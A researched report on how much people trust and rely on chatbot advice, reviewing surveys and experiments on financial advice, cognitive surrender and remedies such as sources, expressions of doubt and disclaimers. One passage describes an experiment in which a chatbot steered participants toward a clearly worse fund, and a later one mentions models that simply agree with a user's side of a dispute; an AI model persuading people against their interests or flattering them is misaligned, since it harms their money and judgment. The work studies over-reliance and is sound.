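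Experiments by Kaur and by Yazan and colleagues found more trust among frequent or familiar users. But younger people in the United Kingdom and the United States use AI more than older people and think worse of it, according to the psychologist Andreas Kappes, cited in the Russian news article *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026). They might use it without trusting it, because their course or job demands it or because their friends use it.

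The signs on the second question suggest that trust is falling or static. Kappes notes that concern about AI is growing in both countries even as more people use it for study, work and their private lives. In October 2026 the US securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 2,100 American investors. Randall (2026) reports in *Investors still want advisors, even as AI expands investment choices* that the survey found falling trust in AI on its own and growing demand for human guidance in every generation.

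People can trust AI alone less and still rely on it more as one of several sources. Affluent investors in an HSBC survey used AI for research but gave human advisers the final say, according to Diamant (2026), in *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust*. In the survey that City AM describes, 81% of people had used banks' websites, so many of those who consulted AI must have used other sources too. An expert told Fox Business that many of the questions people ask AI are about facts, such as how a particular retirement plan works.

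Most of these surveys come from firms that sell financial services or represent those who do, and such firms benefit from the message that people still want a human adviser. The wording also affects how much trust the surveys appear to show. Only 14% of people in Addition Wealth's survey said they "fully" trusted AI with financial decisions, but full trust is a demanding standard, and many people might not say it of their bank. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, which reports a July 2026 survey by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, sets a low standard in its title by comparing AI with TV and celebrities.

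The surveys record only what people say about their advisers, so none of these results measures reliance. Experiments with real money have tested reliance directly.

### Preferring a human and following the machine

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes published three such experiments, with more than 1,250 participants, in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026. They first asked participants whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or from AI, and most chose a human. Participants then looked at investments, decided provisionally how much to put in, and received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser. They could then change the amount, and they stood to win or lose real money.

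This is a judge-advisor experiment, like those that measure weight on advice. Antipov reports that in all three experiments, people changed their answers about as much in response to the AI's advice as to the human's. Musso and Kappes also measured trust in one of the experiments. People who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI's advice when they received it.

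Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with the advice it gives. Someone may object to AI's effect on jobs or art and still find its recommendation about a fund persuasive. If so, a fall in public trust wouldn't protect people from bad advice once they had asked for advice. It might still make them less likely to ask, but the study can't show this because everyone received advice whether or not they wanted it.

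The experiments didn't test whether the AI's advice was accurate or profitable, so they can't show whether the equal influence was sensible. Earlier results from the same project also suggest that preferences matter somewhat. Musso and Kappes (2023) presented two experiments with 138 and 578 people. The results appear in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a conference abstract on two studies with the same total of 716 people. People used human and AI advice to a similar degree overall, but those with a strong preference for one source made better use of its advice.

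Another set of experiments found an even wider gap between which adviser people chose and whose advice they followed. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 people received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. The paper's proposed explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations.

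Participants who saw how their investments were doing along the way lost some of their preference for the AI's advice, because the results distracted them from how good the recommendations were. Investment results are poor feedback. If a recommended fund beats the alternative in 55% of months, it still has a 41% chance of doing worse in most of the first five. A user who judges a chatbot by those five months could easily stop using a good one or keep using a bad one.

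The donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* showed that preferring AI doesn't guarantee that it has more influence either. The preference people state for AI or human advice therefore seems to be a poor guide to which will change their decisions.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether a chatbot's influence is harmful by having participants choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot had just as much influence when participants read that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who earned money for persuading people also influenced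 choices, but significantly less.

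## Wrong answers in everyday questions, and what reduces over-reliance

Most chatbots are not designed to promote a bad choice, as the one in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues was, and they are usually right, at least on easy questions. How often they mislead people depends on how often they are wrong and how often people accept their wrong answers.

### How often errors mislead people

The two rates multiply:

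share of questions on which the chatbot misleads the user = error rate × chance of accepting an error

If a chatbot gets 20% of questions wrong and its user accepts half of those errors, it misleads her on 10% of questions. If a better model gets only 5% wrong, but she has come to trust it and accepts 80% of its errors, it misleads her on 4%. She is better off overall, although she now catches one error in five instead of one in two.

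| | User accepts 50% of errors | User accepts 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wrong on 20% of questions | 10% | 16% |
| Chatbot wrong on 5% of questions | 2.5% | 4% |

If she had stayed as alert as before, the better model would have misled her on only 2.5% of questions. Over-reliance can therefore grow unnoticed as models improve, because people see fewer errors even though they accept a larger share of them. Still, a chatbot that is wrong on 5% of questions can't mislead anyone on more than 5%.

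The total harm also depends on how many questions people ask and how much is at stake. A user who asks the better chatbot 250 questions a month instead of 100 is back to ten misleading answers. Ibrahim and colleagues examined 1,339 reports of harm from AI of all kinds, not only chatbots. The number of cases in which people relied on a system without adequate checks rose between 2015 and 2025, but their share of the total stayed fairly steady. This is consistent with people using AI more, without necessarily becoming less careful.

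Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer might have got the question wrong anyway, so researchers need a comparison group without the chatbot to measure the harm. Two recent sets of experiments had one.

### Questions chosen to make the AI fail

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could always say they didn't know. Some could also get an answer from a language model. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and they chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of the questions wrong.

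In the second experiment, people without the AI said "I don't know" or gave no real answer on 44% of questions, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. The rate without the AI was lower in the other experiments, but when wrong answers carried no penalty, access to the AI always brought it down to 6% or less. Accuracy in the unpaid groups fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. Besides supplying answers people lacked, the AI must therefore have led many to give up answers they would otherwise have got right.

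Only one of the experiments measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 among unpaid participants and from 38 to 74 among those paid for accuracy. The paper's summary that confidence "nearly doubled" therefore fits only the paid group.

Saying "I don't know" less often isn't necessarily a mistake. If a wrong answer costs nothing, copying the AI's suggestion is at least as good as leaving a blank. In the last three experiments, however, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". If p is the chance of being right, then:

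expected gain from answering = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

Answering earns money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment where people were reminded of this before every question, those with the AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time, were right 16% of the time and wrong 76% of the time, and lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without the AI said "I don't know" 41% of the time, were right 27% of the time and lost about half a cent per question. The results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in many search engines.

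Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that. People who had used other chatbots also had some reason to expect right answers, since three newer models often got all but one of the questions right when the researchers tested them. The experiments show how people respond to errors they have no particular reason to expect, like most errors in everyday use.

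### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems that people could solve by thinking but that each had a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known such problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could open a chat with GPT-4o. Without telling them, the researchers had it give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random.

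In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chat and 121 did not. Those with access opened it for just over half the problems. When they opened it, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool but still judge the result.

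Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. This figure is often quoted without mentioning that it covers only the problems on which participants opened the chat. They opened it for 53% of the problems on which it would have been wrong, so they followed it on about 42% of those problems (0.53 × 0.80). Some of those people would also have chosen the tempting wrong answer on their own.

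The harm is better judged against people who had no AI, who solved 46% of the problems. People with access solved 71% when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong, so wrong answers from the AI lowered accuracy by about 14 points and right ones raised it by 25. Although the AI was wrong about half the time, people with access solved about 51% on average, slightly more than people without it. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, access would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was wrong on less than about 64% of the problems.

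Confidence rose more than accuracy. People with access rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without. Confidence was not reliably lower among people who had received more of the wrong answers.

Trust was the clearest predictor of following wrong answers. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation higher in trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, although participants rated their trust only afterwards, as in the experiments by Yazan and colleagues. People who did better on a short reasoning test had only about a quarter of the odds of following one. Those who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often, but when they did, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its errors.

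Shaw and Nave see AI as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they think AI now influences decisions as much as the other two. The experiments don't establish this, because people would behave much the same if they were simply taking advice from a source they expected to be right.

### Planted errors and ordinary use

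Researchers can estimate how often people accept a chatbot's errors by showing them deliberately wrong answers. This doesn't measure how often chatbots make errors, because the researchers choose how many of the answers are wrong.

The acceptance rate may not carry over to ordinary use either, because it can depend on the error rate. Someone who sees an AI fail on half of the problems has several chances to become suspicious, while someone whose chatbot fails once in 50 answers may stop looking for errors, as operators of reliable automation did in earlier research. Acceptance outside the laboratory could therefore be higher than 80%. It could also be lower, because people often know something about the subject, care about the result and can ask again. The errors in these experiments were also unusually hard to resist, since Shaw and Nave chose the wrong answers that people find most tempting,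 and the questions included details few people remember, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

Neither study tested whether experienced chatbot users accept more errors. Marcoccia and colleagues describe no question about earlier use. Shaw and Nave measured trust but don't establish whether it grows or shrinks with experience. In the experiments by Yazan and colleagues, frequent users reported more trust, but that doesn't show that familiarity leads to cognitive surrender.

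### Which remedies make people more selective

Anything that makes people distrust a chatbot will reduce over-reliance, but it may also make them reject good advice. A remedy works better if it makes people accept fewer wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones. Three experiments allow us to compare these two effects.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included an explanation, links to sources or both.

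In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups saw answers from an AI search engine, and half of those answers were again wrong. In two of those groups, half of the answers expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

The third experiment, by Shaw and Nave, combined payment for right answers with immediate feedback.

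| Change | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation added | 78% → 83% | 67% → 78% |
| Sources added | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |
| Explanation and sources added | 78% → 77% | 67% → 80% |
| Explanation contradicts itself | 83% → 70% | No cases |
| Doubt in the first person | 56% → 48% | 92% → 89% |
| Impersonal doubt | 67% → 52% | 95% → 83% |
| Payment and feedback | 80% → 58% | 88% → 92% |

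The rows are not fully comparable. The figures for yes-or-no questions include people who would have given the same answer without the AI, while the figures for payment and feedback count only problems where people had opened the chat.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Explanations made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. A language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer, so the reasons don't necessarily expose the mistake. Loan assessors in the experiment by He and colleagues also over-relied more when they could explore explanations.

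Sources helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This may be partly because careful people both open sources and think harder. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people talked through their reasoning while using ChatGPT. They opened sources more often than people in the larger study (64% against 26%), perhaps because someone was watching.

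The links in the experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources could make matters worse by making a wrong answer more credible. People were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when the AI's wrong answer came with an explanation and sources (26% of the time) than when it came by itself (65%). In the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, the people who kept asking questions were the ones who found the right figures.

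The benefit of adding an explanation to a chatbot's sources depends on how accurate the chatbot is. With sources alone, people answered correctly 73% of the time when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong. With an explanation as well, the figures were 80% and 23%. If those rates held at other levels of accuracy, adding an explanation would produce more correct answers overall when the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time, although people would also accept more of its errors.

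Contradictions in the explanations helped people notice errors. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. Among wrong answers with explanations, people accepted 70% of those that contradicted themselves and 83% of the rest. But the contradictions arose by chance in the answers to only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain the difference. No right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a harmless slip would also have led people to reject good answers.

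A user can look for such contradictions without new software, for example by comparing an answer's figures with its conclusion. But this won't catch an error in a consistent answer, and most of the wrong answers in the experiment were consistent.

### Expressions of doubt

In the medical experiment, people whose AI expressed doubt in the first person answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. Doubt worded impersonally brought a smaller gain, to 68%, that could be due to chance.

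Impersonal doubt seems to have changed how people responded to the doubtful answers more than first-person doubt did, including when those answers were right. First-person doubt seems to have also made people warier of answers given without any doubt. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that saw no doubt at all. These breakdowns by right and wrong answers were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the overall gain in accuracy.

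The AI expressed doubt at random, so its doubt didn't indicate which answers were wrong. A chatbot that expressed doubt more often when it was wrong should help people more, because they would lose less confidence in its right answers. Kim and colleagues note, though, that language models are often overconfident. Companies may also hesitate to add expressions of doubt, since those in the first person made participants less willing to use the system.

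People without AI answered 74% of the questions correctly, slightly more than any group that had it. They reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without it answered 65% correctly, compared with 33% for people who had it. Much of the harm may therefore have come from the AI's answers replacing internet searches.

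### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Many chatbots always display a reminder that they can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a reminder and two other remedies with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated how many beans were in each of two jars. They then saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

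One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. In another group's advice, colour marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A third group saw the model's reasoning but had to work out for themselves which answer it supported. The researchers compared each group with people who saw ordinary advice, using this ratio:

appropriate reliance = share of helpful advice followed / share of harmful advice followed

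Someone who follows 60% of helpful advice and 40% of harmful advice scores 1.5, while someone who can't tell the two apart scores 1. The ratio can be misleading by itself, because someone who follows 6% of helpful advice and 3% of harmful advice scores 2 despite ignoring nearly all the helpful advice.

On the logic questions, only the reminder reliably improved the ratio (p = 0.04). People who saw it followed more of the helpful advice and less of the harmful advice. Withholding the answer and highlighting also made people resist harmful advice, but they seemed to follow less of the helpful advice too, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the three remedies improved the ratio for the jars, where withholding the answer made people more likely to ignore helpful advice and take much more time.

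The evidence that the reminder worked is weak. Each person answered only two logic questions, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so one favourable result could easily be luck.

Bo and colleagues suspect that a fixed reminder would become less effective as people got used to it, which would make it least useful to the people most familiar with chatbots. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, too few to test this. However, about 70% of participants used chatbots at least monthly and had probably seen similar reminders before. Putting the reminder inside the answer may have made it harder to ignore than a line at the edge of the screen.

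Selective warnings might stay effective for longer. If 5 answers in 100 are wrong and every answer carries a warning, 95 of the 100 warnings are false alarms. If the chatbot instead marks only 10 answers as doubtful, and these include 4 of the 5 errors, 40% of the warnings are correct rather than 5%. Users then have a better reason to keep checking.

People may treat an answer without a warning as safe and so accept the fifth error more readily. There was little sign of this in the medical experiment. When wrong answers included no expression of doubt, people who had seen doubt expressed in other answers resisted them at least as well as people who had never seen it. But they saw only eight answers, and users who have learned over months that warnings are usually accurate might become more complacent about answers without them.

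### Payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people without payment or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right answers. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

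The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, and feedback alone made a large difference in the repeated conversations that Jones and colleagues studied. Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment alone. In the version with reminders, payment reduced the average number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and raised their accuracy from 11% to 16%. That was still far below the 27% accuracy of people without the AI.

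The tasks may explain part of the difference. A person with a reason to be careful can rework a puzzle about a bat and a ball, but can't work out what car a character drives in a film they have never seen. Motivation helps most when people can check the answer. The tenant has plenty of reason to be careful about her deposit, but she can't work out what the law allows just by being careful.

Chatbot users won't be paid for being right, but they can write down a provisional answer before asking the chatbot. Bo and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing advice, because they expected people to over-rely more if the advice came first. This precaution takes little effort, although the experiment didn't compare the two orders.

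### Health, money and personal disputes

Checking every answer would waste much of the time that a chatbot saves. As a rough rule, checking is worthwhile if:

error rate × share of errors the check would catch × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose a wrong answer would lose the tenant her $2,000 deposit, the chatbot is wrong on 5% of questions like hers, and the tenants' association would catch 80% of the errors. Calling the association is then worth $80 to her on average (0.05 × 0.8 × 2,000). Checking a recipe that would waste $5 of ingredients is worth 20 cents at the same rates. She doesn't know the error rate, but even at 1% the call is worth $16, so she should probably make it.

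Feedback on health advice is often late and hard to interpret. If 80 of 100 rashes clear up within two weeks whatever people do, useless advice will seem to have worked in those 80 cases. People who recover after following it may trust the chatbot more the next time, when the symptom could be more serious.

Sources and expressions of doubt are the most promising remedies, since many medical facts are easy to look up. But it may matter whether people look them up before or after reading the chatbot's answer. People in the medical experiment who searched without seeing an AI answer did well. In the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people had already read the chatbot's answer, and opening websites didn't predict more correct answers. Someone with a health question might therefore do better to read a reliable page before asking the chatbot, though the two experiments used different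 questions and neither tested this directly. The medical questions were also about general facts, and people may behave differently when they are worried about their own symptoms.

Financial advice usually mixes facts people can check today with forecasts they can't. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fund that charges 1% a year over a similar one that charges 0.2%. If both earn 5% a year before charges, $10,000 grows to about $21,900 in the first fund after 20 years and $25,500 in the second. The investor may never notice the missing $3,600, because the balance rises either way. Looking up the charges takes a few minutes and reveals the mistake more clearly than waiting for returns would.

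Personal disputes are harder because there may be no right answer to look up. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance on advice about life choices is harder to detect than in medicine or programming, and could matter more because it can affect people's well-being and sense of who they are. The tests of sources, doubt and disclaimers all used questions with known answers, so they can't show whether these remedies would help with a decision like forgiving a friend.

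Asking for several opinions may not help much if they all come from AI. Constantin describes Moot, an app in which five AI personas debate a user's choice and vote on it. If five advisers were each wrong 20% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be wrong about 6% of the time. But if all five run on the same model and have read the same one-sided account, they may make the same mistake, and the majority could be wrong nearly 20% of the time. A unanimous vote would then make the user more confident without being much better evidence than a single opinion.

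Telling a chatbot to be critical doesn't solve the problem either. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the disagreeing model criticised everyone, so it was no better a guide to who was at fault than the agreeing one. Both models had only the user's account of the dispute. The user can get the other side by talking to the other person involved, or to someone who knows them both.
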